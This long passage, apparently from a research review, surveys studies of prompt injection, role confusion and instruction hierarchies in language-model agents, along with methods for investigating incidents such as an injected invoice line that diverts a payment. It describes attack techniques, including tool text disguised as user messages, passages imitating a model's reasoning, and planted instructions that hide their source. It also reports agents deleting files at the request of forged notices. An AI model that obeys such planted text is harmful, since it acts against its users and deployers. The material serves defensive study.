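If a model completes a task 80% of the time without a conflict and 60% with one, its resistance is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing keeps a model's general weakness at a task from being counted as disobedience. Training raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, on tests that included planted text in tool results. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one, a sign that it had become too defensive. Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the new training.

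Both studies measure part of the developer's contribution, the effect of one training decision. The same user message may override a deployer's instruction in one version of a model and have no effect in another.

### Instructions inside tool results

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared two kinds of conflict across 32 model configurations, including closed models. In one, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In the other, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. The paper reports how often, as a percentage, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

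| Model | System against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Models that did well on one test usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.83. But Grok and Claude obeyed the system message almost equally often, while their scores on tool text differed by 39 points. So even if an assistant reliably obeys its deployer, an investigator can't assume that it ignored a planted instruction.

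Resistance also depended on the kind of instruction. On average, models resisted 80% of attempts to extract private information through tool text, but only 50% of attempts to change the format or language of the reply. The payments case resembles a third category, in which the tool text changes the target or details of an action the user requested. Models resisted 77% of those attempts.

A deployer can warn the model in the system message not to trust instructions in tool results. The most detailed warning raised average resistance from 63% to 76%. Grok's rose from 31% to 89%, while Nova's rose only from 32% to 35%. Whether leaving out a warning contributed to an incident therefore depends heavily on the model.

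Models resisted planted text 72% of the time when the user described the result they wanted, and 68% of the time when the user named the tool to use. The planted text's success therefore depended slightly on how the user worded an innocent request, though this doesn't make the user responsible.

### Separating position, role and label

In most of these experiments, changing an instruction's source changes several things at once, because a system message usually comes first, carries the system's role tag and reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues designed their study to separate position, role and label, where a label is a line of ordinary text such as "Operator policy for this deployment."

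The researchers used 1,080 scenarios covering five types of task: choosing a tool, choosing where to write a file, formatting output, ordering three steps, and deciding whether to refuse an action. AI agents wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Up to five sources gave incompatible instructions, and software identified which instruction the reply had followed. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction the same but changed how it was delivered.

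The study covered 14 models whose weights anyone can download, from 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. Twelve were Qwen models, which the researchers ran both with and without written reasoning, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below count only replies that followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

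The table gives the range of results within each family. The first two rows come from conflicts between a user's instruction and a saved note, in which the task always came last. The last two rows compare a real system message with the same text, including its label, placed in a user message.

| Measurement | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
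| First instruction wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Deployer's instruction, sent first, beats a later source | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of the real system role in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |
| Effect of the real system role in formatting tasks | −4 to +3 points | −4 to +13 points | +11 to +14 points |

Position had a large effect, but whether the first or the later instruction had the advantage depended on whether they shared a message. When they did, the first won more often in every configuration. Splitting them into separate messages reduced how often the first won by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the later one then won more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. In tests of other models, Geng and colleagues had found that order made little difference within one message.

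When two instructions in the same deployer message conflicted, the gpt-oss models followed the first about 70% of the time. This preference also conflicts with a rule that Guo and colleagues gave to a model that checked for violations of the hierarchy. Under that rule, the later of two instructions with equal authority replaces the earlier one.

The least expected result was that, in tool and file tasks, models in all 26 configurations followed a policy less often when it was sent first in the real system message than when the same words came in a user message. The system role may not be the cause. The software that formats the input puts tool descriptions in or next to the system message, so moving the policy to a user message also moved it away from those descriptions. In formatting tasks, which offered no task tools, no configuration showed a clear penalty for using the system message.

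Role and position also affected each other. These figures show how often the deployer's instruction won across all types of task:

| Delivery of the deployer's instruction | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-8B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real system or deployer message, first | 74.9% | 9.9% |
| Same text in a user message, first | 67.9% | 36.7% |
| Real system or deployer message, last | 87.6% | 33.2% |
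| Same text in a user message, last | 54.2% | 50.9% |

In gpt-oss-120b, moving the instruction to the end helped it when it had the real role but hurt it when it had only the label. The real role's advantage over the label therefore grew from 7 points at the start to 33 at the end. In Qwen3-8B, moving the instruction to the end helped in both cases, and the real role was a disadvantage in both positions.

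OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the hierarchy, which probably explains some of the difference between the families. But the families also use different message formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. When instructions conflicted, the gpt-oss models often took no action and, for instance, asked a question instead. If those replies count as not following the deployer's instruction at the start, gpt-oss-120b followed that instruction 51% of the time and the smaller gpt-oss model 35%.

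When models chose between two conflicting instructions, at most 3% of their replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged. An investigator reading a log will therefore seldom find a statement that the model noticed one instruction and rejected it.

### Conflicts among three or more sources

An agent may read conflicting instructions from a deployer, a user and a document at the same time. Testing the sources in pairs doesn't settle which will win when all three are present, as Laddha and colleagues demonstrate with an example. Suppose that in each run a model ranks instructions A, B and C in some order and follows the highest-ranked one it has been given. Two models might use these orders with different probabilities:

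| First model | Second model |
|---|---|
| A, B, C: 50% | A, B, C: 20% |
| B, A, C: 20% | B, A, C: 50% |
| C, B, A: 30% | C, A, B: 30% |

Both models follow instruction A over instruction B half the time, and follow each of these over instruction C 70% of the time. Testing two instructions at a time therefore couldn't distinguish the models, however many tests were run. But when all three instructions are present, the first model follows A 50% of the time and B 20%, while the second follows A 20% of the time and B 50%.

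The researchers therefore tested groups of three and five sources directly. Predictions based on pairs improved in every configuration when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the task. Chance still played a large part. Even forecasts based on the observed results for each group of sources in each order were right about which source the model followed in only 44% to 70% of replies, so a single reply is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

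The researchers numbered the instructions by priority and told models that lower numbers took precedence. Writing out their reasoning helped most Qwen models follow this rule, but no configuration reliably followed even two priority levels in 95% of its usable replies.

### What it means to blame the system prompt

Suppose a payments assistant's system message says to pay only approved suppliers, an invoice names someone else, and the assistant pays that person. If the assistant runs on a Qwen model, the invoice's later position is a simpler explanation than the model treating the invoice as more authoritative than the deployer. An honest instruction in the same position might also have overridden the policy.

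Suppose a model follows the system message over a conflicting instruction. If deleting the system message changes the output, its text had an effect, but that doesn't show that the effect came from the system role. The same words might have worked as well in a user message, or might have failed if the deployer had put them second in a list. Saying "the system prompt caused it" can therefore mislead readers about the role even when the text did affect the output.

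The distinction affects who is responsible for the result. The deployer usually writes the policy and decides how to assemble the messages, but the developer designs the format and trains the model to interpret it. If GPT-6.2 responds to the position of instructions as gpt-oss does, OpenAI's decision to move the deployer's instructions to the end of the input makes the model more likely to follow them in a conflict, even though no deployer has changed their wording.

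Laddha and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so their percentages can't be applied to one. Models can differ widely. In IH-Benchmark, Qwen 3 235B resisted tool text 5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always resisted it. Most of the instructions in Laddha and colleagues' tests were also only a line long. When they placed instructions inside realistic documents and prompts, the deployer's instruction, sent first, won 15 to 30 percentage points less often in the gpt-oss models. In the Qwen models, it won more often in some cases and less often in others.

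### An experiment for a deployed system

To find out why one instruction won in a particular product, an investigator can recreate the conflict in a test copy of the product and change one feature at a time:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Swap the two instructions between their sources | Whether the model prefers one instruction's content |
| Reverse their order | Position |
| Put them in one message, then in separate messages | The message boundary |
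| Move the policy to a user message and keep its label and place | The system role |
| Keep the role and place but remove or reword the label | Wording |

In the payments case, the two instructions could name two harmless test accounts. If the assistant still pays the same account after the swap, its choice depends on something about that account or its name. If it pays whichever account is named in the invoice, some feature of the invoice is the cause, and the remaining changes can help identify it.

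The investigator should test combinations of changes as well as single changes, because in gpt-oss-120b the effect of an instruction's role differed between the start and the end of the input. The investigator should also test each instruction without a conflicting one. To check whether nearby tool descriptions weaken a policy, the investigator can offer the same tools in a formatting task that doesn't require them. If the model then follows the policy less often, the descriptions are a likely cause.

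Each arrangement needs many runs. If win rates are near 50%, 100 independent runs of each of two arrangements give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference. Halving that margin takes 400 runs of each.

Some of these changes may be impossible on a closed model. A deployer can reorder its own messages and reword its labels, but it can't move a system message that the developer inserted or change the software that formats the input. Separating the effects of those features requires the developer's help or an open model, which may behave differently. Even a complete experiment shows only which features of the input changed which instruction the model followed, not whether the model internally distinguishes a real system message from text that imitates one. Researchers study that question with probes of the model's internal signals.

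## Whether a model registers who is speaking

The payments assistant could have gone wrong in two ways. The model may have processed the planted line as part of an invoice and followed it anyway, or it may have processed the line as if the user had typed it. A removal test can't distinguish between these explanations, because deleting the line stops the false payment in both cases.

If the second explanation is right, the user still didn't cause the output, because the user never wrote the line. The injected text did cause it, but that description leaves out how: the text produced internal signals that normally come from a user's command. The distinction matters most to the developer, because a model that confuses speakers needs different training from one that identifies them correctly and then obeys the wrong one.

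### How a role probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from a model's internal vectors. A probe that identifies the speaker is hard to train on ordinary conversations, because the role tag and the writing style nearly always indicate the same speaker. User messages have user tags and read like requests, so the probe might learn only to recognise requests.

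Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this problem by keeping the words the same. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put every passage under five tags in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply and tool result. Only the tags could then explain a difference between the vectors. They ignored the vectors of the tags themselves and trained a classifier on the vector h of each token in the passage:

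P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Training sets the weights w and b for each role. The probability for "user" is the token's user score, which the paper calls "Userness".

The researchers tested the probes, which had not been trained on conversations, on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's private reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation under user tags, the private reasoning still had a reasoning score of 85%, and its user score was 2%.

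They then moved the users' messages in 200 real conversations under tool tags, as if the messages had arrived in a web page or file.

| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

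The middle column would be close to zero if the tags determined the score. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. They conclude that models represent "tagged as a user" and "sounds like a user" with the same internal signal.

A high user score from the probe shows only that a passage's vector resembles those of text under user tags. A passage that reads like a request has to score high for some role, because the probabilities must add up to one. The model might still record the real tag separately, in a way the probe doesn't detect.

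### Higher scores and more compliance

The next experiment tested whether the user score predicts what an agent does. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b web pages to summarise and planted in them a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command's wording the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions presented the command as the user's and others as a tool's. They averaged the user score over the command's own tokens and ran 1,000 trials. The agent complied in 2% of trials in the lowest band of scores and 70% in the highest.

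Presenting a command as the user's might make it more persuasive and also raise its user score, even if the score itself has no effect on compliance. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the role claimed in each version. With the claimed role held constant, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.8, so the score helps predict compliance even when the claimed role is known.

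Another experiment used planted passages that imitated a model's private reasoning. When the researchers reworded these passages in a plainer style but kept their arguments, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the passages' reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. This is good evidence that style affects compliance, but weaker evidence that it does so through the signal the probe measures, because rewording a passage changes many other signals too.

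### Content and structure

Style is only one of the cues models use to identify who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a message's content (its meaning and style) from its structure (the formatting around it). An attacker can imitate the content of a user's message, its structure, or both.

To compare content and structure as cues, the researchers gave models a finished conversation and asked whether a short passage in it came from a tool. In one version the content was misleading. In the other the messages contained random web text and only the structure was misleading. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content than with misleading structure. The results also depended on the question's wording, so they only roughly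 indicate which cue each model relies on more.

A model can reliably tell who is speaking from the real role tags, because they use reserved token numbers that ordinary text cannot produce. Edelman and colleagues proved that even a two-layer transformer can identify the speaker from these tokens alone. However, ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to do this. In normal conversations, content and formatting indicate the same speaker as the reserved tokens, so a model that relies on them instead still gets the right answer.

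Training against one kind of imitation didn't solve the problem of misidentified speakers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content and another on misleading structure, then tested both on examples kept out of training. The table shows how often each version identified the speaker correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on misleading structure |
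|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own formatting | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other formatting | 0% | 36% | 100% |

A developer could report excellent resistance to one kind of attack even if the model had no reliable way to tell who was speaking.

### Disguised text compared with a real user

The same researchers measured how much of a user's authority a tool result can gain when its text is disguised as a user message. On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, they had the user ask for each of the attacker's tasks directly, then put the same request in a disguised tool result.

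| Model | Followed the user | Followed the disguised text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The ratio is more informative than the raw success rate, because a model may refuse some of these tasks whoever asks. A ratio near 100% means that the model complied with the disguised text almost as often as it would have with a real user. Claude Opus 5's ratio of 104% is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't show that the model complied more often with the disguised text.

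These attacks were much more successful than AgentDojo's standard one, which rarely worked on Gemini 3 Pro in the CausalArmor tests. The attacker also had easier conditions, because the software passed the planted text to the model unchanged. Under the benchmark's default formatting of tool results, the disguise still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. With another common format, it worked on both at about 83% of the user's rate. A deployer's choice of format can therefore affect whether a disguise succeeds.

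### Using a probe as a detector

The software that assembles the input always has a record of which text came from a tool. It can therefore flag any part of a tool result that a probe classifies as coming from another source.

Edelman and colleagues built such a detector for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They trained its probe on imitation conversations with real role tags but random tokens as messages, so the probe couldn't rely on meaningful content. The probe reads the vectors from every layer and scores each token. The detector uses the highest score in a tool result, so an attacker can't hide a planted passage by surrounding it with harmless text.

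For both models, the detector could catch more than 99% of the disguised passages without flagging any of about 2,150 clean runs. It did better than the best of more than 100 probes built with Ye and colleagues' method and than probes trained directly on examples of attacks. The tests counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. They used prepared disguises, so they don't show how well the detector would do against text designed to evade it.

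The detector also tests only for text that the model attributes to the wrong speaker. If a false invoice names a payee in ordinary invoice language, the model may correctly register it as tool text and still send the money to that payee. A low user score on the planted line would therefore be evidence against role confusion, but the line could still have caused the payment.

### Conflicts that a model registers but doesn't resolve

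A model might identify both speakers correctly and still follow the wrong one. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked for internal signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions. Some conflicts were between the system and the user, and others used Geng and colleagues' social cues, such as a majority opinion against a minority one.

Before the model generated any text, probes could predict which instruction it would follow. Their performance rose sharply over the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. The signals that predicted which instruction the model would follow in system–user conflicts were largely separate from those for social cues.

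Zeng then calculated how much each instruction's tokens added, through attention, to the score of the first output token. In 25.6% of system–user conflicts, one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it, which the paper interprets as the model detecting the conflict. The system message raised the score in only about 11% of those cases. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the two instructions had opposite effects less often, 16.4% of the time, but the majority's instruction prevailed in about 72% of the cases where they did. The paper describes all these percentages as shares of all prompts, but 72% can only be a share of the detected conflicts.

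The calculation has the same limits as other attention-based tracing, and it covers only one output token in one small model. Still, it suggests that a model can show internal signs of a conflict without favouring the system message.

### Does the signal cause the behaviour?

A probe shows that a model's vectors contain some information, which the model may or may not use. Researchers test for use by leaving the text unchanged and editing the vectors themselves. A common method, called steering, adds a multiple α of some direction v to a vector:

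h′ = h + αv

Zeng tried this on a question where the system and user instructions called for answers of different lengths. Steering shortened the answer regardless of which instruction called for a short one. Zeng concludes that steering strengthened instruction-following in general, but it may simply have made answers shorter.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with the same model. A probe predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier that saw only which instructions were in conflict and how the researchers had presented them reached 80%, so much of the prediction didn't require the model's vectors. Steering along an average of four probes' directions raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. Steering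 along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a probe can predict behaviour very well even when steering along its direction has little effect.

Those probes predict the winner of a conflict. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a signal closer to the speaker's role, which marks whether the model should carry out a piece of text or treat it as data. They put the same command in a request to execute it and in a request to summarise it, and found the direction d along which Qwen-2.5-7B's vectors differed. They then took pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and swapped only the part of the vector that lay along d:

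h′ = h + d(d · (h_other − h))

In layers 18 to 22, swapping this part changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs. Swapping everything else changed it in only 4% to 7%. The same swap never changed the choice in layers 8 to 16.

This does not prove that the role signal controls behaviour, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions. A direction that encoded only the difference between instructions and data should not turn a weather request into a calculation, so this one probably also encoded which tool to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not isolate role.

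The tests on planted text gave mixed results. In a simple controlled task, editing along the role direction cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. On AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, the same kind of edit left the rate near its starting level of 34.6%. Editing along a direction calculated from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%, so editing the vectors could change the outcome there, even though the role direction had little effect.

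The layer also matters. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could detect an attack in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. They then replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped about 90% of the attacks that had succeeded. Those attacks were in the user's message. When the instruction was inside a retrieved document, as in the payments case, the replacement worked at most 43.3% of the time, and a random vector of the same size worked equally often.

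### Evidence that something else is involved

Some probes meant to identify the source of a text may detect its wording instead. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes that separated a user's text from retrieved text almost perfectly, but the same method separated two phrasings attributed to the same source. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using identical words under every tag.

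Leong steered seven open models along source directions, and none of the 1,895 outputs changed. The main test checked only whether an output mentioned the tool, so it would have missed a switch from using the tool to naming it in a refusal. Stricter tests on three of the models also found no change. These results don't support the idea that the source signal controls the action, though they don't rule out an effect.

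A behavioural test by Leong suggests that some attacks have a simpler explanation than confusion about who wrote the planted text. The agent may tend to do what any text asks. In the test, ten commercial models with permissive instructions received a casual request from a colleague to delete some old files, which gave a reason but claimed no special authority. Every model complied in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six complied more often than when a forged official notice told them to delete files.

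The probe scores also fit poorly with one result about instructions placed late in the input. Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b the system score falls the later the text appears. A correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. If this score determined how much authority the model gives a message, tagging a late message should make little difference. But when Laddha and colleagues put the deployer's instruction last, the same model followed it in 87.8% of conflicts when it was sent in its real role, and in 62.8% when the same words were in a user message. They used gpt-oss's separate deployer role, so the two experiments don't match exactly, but the tag clearly affected behaviour late in the input.

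In the payments case, a high user score would be evidence that the planted line resembled a user's message inside the model. To show that this resemblance caused the payment, an investigator would have to edit the vectors at that line to lower the score, without changing the text, and run the assistant again. As a control, the investigator would also try random edits of the same size. If only the targeted edit restored the correct payee, role confusion would be a well-supported explanation.

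### Asking the model who sent the text

An investigator without access to the vectors might ask the model directly. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote part of an earlier message and ask whether the user had sent it. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B wrongly attributed the planted text to the user in every attack tested, but made no such mistake about clean tool results. The wrong answers were useful evidence that the disguise had worked.

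The method failed when the planted text also included instructions for answering questions about its source. The share of attacks it revealed fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen, while the probe still detected all of them. An attacker can therefore influence what the model says about the source as well as what the model does, as in the earlier test where planted texts included instructions for GPT-4o not to cite them.

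Models also seldom volunteer that their instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues reported that at most 2.92% of replies did so, but they searched for fixed keyword patterns, which could miss unusual phrasings.

Keyword searches can also count replies as showing recognition when they don't. Leong asked models to analyse a forged notice before acting, and a keyword search classed all 150 of GPT-4.1-mini's replies as detecting the forgery. Two other models that read the replies did not agree that any of them had. In 149 of the replies, GPT-4.1-mini had repeated terms from the question while denying that they applied.

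In a new version of the experiment, models deleted the files in 509 of 3,000 trials after Leong had asked them to analyse the notice. Both judging models found doubt about the notice in only 25 of those 509 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also expressed doubt when there was no attack, calling a harmless maintenance note suspicious in all 150 trials.

Questioning a model can also change its behaviour. GPT-5.4 deleted the files in all 150 trials when nobody asked it to analyse the notice, and in none when Leong asked. An investigator should therefore question the model in a copy of the conversation that already includes the disputed action, and check its answer against the application's records.

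## Whether a verdict survives replay, error and manipulation

Most of the experiments so far examined one reply or one proposed action. A real incident often comes at the end of a long run, in which an agent has read many documents, called tools and saved notes. By the time someone notices a false payment, the run is over, and the investigator has a log that every company involved has a reason to dispute.

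The log may not record how the planted text got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports. The log helped an analyst rule out the web pages and suspect a poisoned file in GPT-Researcher's document collection, but it didn't record which function had loaded the file. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text, and the log narrowed these only to 1,518.

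The researchers built a tool that groups these calls by the kind of source they read, and an analyst using it found the right call in all eight incidents tested. The tool covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, not agents whose model chooses the next step. Finding the call also doesn't identify the poisoned file unless the application logged the file's name at the time.

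*AgentTracer* (2026) traces an injection back through an agent's recorded reasoning and tool calls, and works less well when the reasoning is unavailable. If the planted text came from a saved note, the method can search older logs for the call that saved it.

### Asking a model to read the log

The simplest way to analyse a log is to give it to a language model and ask who was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of this approach that uses failed runs by teams of agents. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

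A judging model may score higher on later tests without having worked out what happened. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a newer test whose designers inserted one error into each run. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found it every time. The classifier scored each step without seeing the others, so it could not have noticed that a step contradicted an earlier one. It must have relied on wording that gave the inserted errors away.

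In nearly all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models on the correct answers. These models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points.

How well a method finds inserted errors is also a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones. On another benchmark, a word-frequency classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of those that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. An investigator can use a model's verdict to decide which step to test first, but shouldn't treat it as a finding.

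### Re-running the agent from one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests a suspected step by having the agent take it again. The software keeps all the earlier actions as recorded, asks the same model to choose the action at step k again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times. If a harmful outcome scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, then:

effect of step k = score of the original run − average score of the new runs

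The model, its instructions and everything it had read before step k stay the same, so a large effect means the harm was still avoidable when the agent reached that step.

Suppose an agent makes payments in four steps: it lists the bills, chooses a payee, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. Suppose also that it chooses the false payee half the time, and that the later steps simply carry out its choice.

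| Step taken again | False payments in the new runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List the bills | 50% | 0.5 |
| Choose the payee | 50% | 0.5 |
| Call the payment tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Listing the bills seems as important as choosing the payee, although it did not affect the choice. When the agent restarts from the list, it must also choose the payee again, and it chooses correctly half the time. For the same reason, every step before the decisive one looks like a cause.

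Shah deals with this by naming the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero. In the example, that is the choice of payee. The rule correctly excludes the call to the payment tool, which sent the money but only carried out an earlier decision.

The verdict can depend on how many runs the investigator can do. If the agent had a 2% chance of stopping at the payment call, 20 runs would probably miss it, while 1,000 would probably detect it, making the payment call the decisive step under the rule. An investigator should therefore report the effect of every step, as well as which step the rule selects.

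Shah tested the method only on two synthetic models with known answers, not on a real agent. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step. In the other, harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Shah's Shapley values for those two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

The method also identifies a step, but the dispute is usually over which party is responsible. To learn why the agent chose the false payee, the investigator has to change what the agent read before choosing. Shah's software can replace a tool result or edit the conversation at a chosen step, so the investigator can remove the planted line and compare how often the agent pays the false payee with and without it.

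*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a proposed correction and counts the step as responsible if any of three corrections turns failure into success. This finds steps where a correction could have repaired the run, which may come well after the original mistake. For example, a final check could have stopped the false payment even though it played no part in choosing the payee.

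The researchers reported repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs. They re-executed the corrected runs only on a coding benchmark, which accounted for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, they relied on a prediction of what would have happened, so those repairs are weaker evidence.

### Whether the replay matches the original

To rerun an agent from midway, software has to restore the files, databases and running programs as they were then. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should restore such a state, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. They also want investigators to measure how often a restored run matches the original when nothing is changed. None of the methods they reviewed, including Shah's, reported this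 figure.

A restored run can differ from the live run even when the restored data match the original. In one experiment, researchers took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script replaced the language model. Every restored snapshot had the same hash as the original, a short code calculated from the saved data that changes if the data change. The restored program also started with the same seed, the number that determines its sequence of random numbers. The restored run still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

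The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. The live run had already used some of those numbers before the snapshot, while the restored run started from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched at both rates.

Comparing restored copies would have missed the fault, because all five copies of each snapshot restarted from the same wrong place and so always agreed. Checking the final grade would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the grade never changed. A real agent might respond to a failed call by trying another tool or supplier. The experiment didn't include a model, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

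A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which is that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers together. This slightly changes the rounding, which can be enough to change a token.

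This problem has engineering solutions, and many outputs are already nearly the same when regenerated. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a study in which regenerating an output with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of its tokens. But a single different token can change a payee's name or the choice of tool, and the rest of the run may then differ too.

Replay is harder on a model that another company runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of replies from such a model. The requests in each pair were identical and used the same seed, but none of the replies matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the other company's service may have ignored the seed.

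If exact replay is impossible, the investigator can compare outcome rates over many runs, using the restored agent with its history unchanged as the control. Suppose the control pays the false payee in 60% of runs, and deleting the planted line lowers this to 10%. The line's measured effect is then 50 percentage points. Treating the original incident as a 100% baseline would wrongly give 90 points.

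The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. If the agent had already saved the false payee in an address book, deleting the planted line from its history would leave that entry in place. The agent might still pay the wrong person, as could happen in AttriGuard's second run. To measure the line's full effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the agent read the line, or delete the line and restore the address book.

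### Keeping the words and changing the source

The tests that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend include a provenance swap, which keeps a passage identical and changes only the role that supposedly supplied it. In the payments case, the investigator could move the planted line from a tool result to a user message and run the assistant again. Deleting the line shows whether its words affected the result, and the swap shows whether their apparent source did too.

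Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran such a test on single errors in mathematics and logic problems. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of saved memory. They used 30 problems per setting and counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The last three columns of the table show the change from the first, in percentage points.

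| Model, on mathematics | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside role produced a statistically significant increase. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' failure to flag their own errors was largely due to the role label. But repetition may explain part of the increase, because the claim appeared once in the first version and twice in the others, which may have drawn attention to it.

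Differences between the outside roles are better evidence of the effect of role, because all of those versions repeat the claim. Llama rejected the claim 57 percentage points more often when a user repeated it than when a tool did. The test measured only whether a model pointed out the error, and models often reached the right answer without doing so.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a larger experiment that would apply the swap to complete agent tasks, but haven't run it. In a real investigation, a swap also needs the control described above. Otherwise, a change in the payment rate might come from a faulty restoration instead of the new role.

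### Audita's signed records

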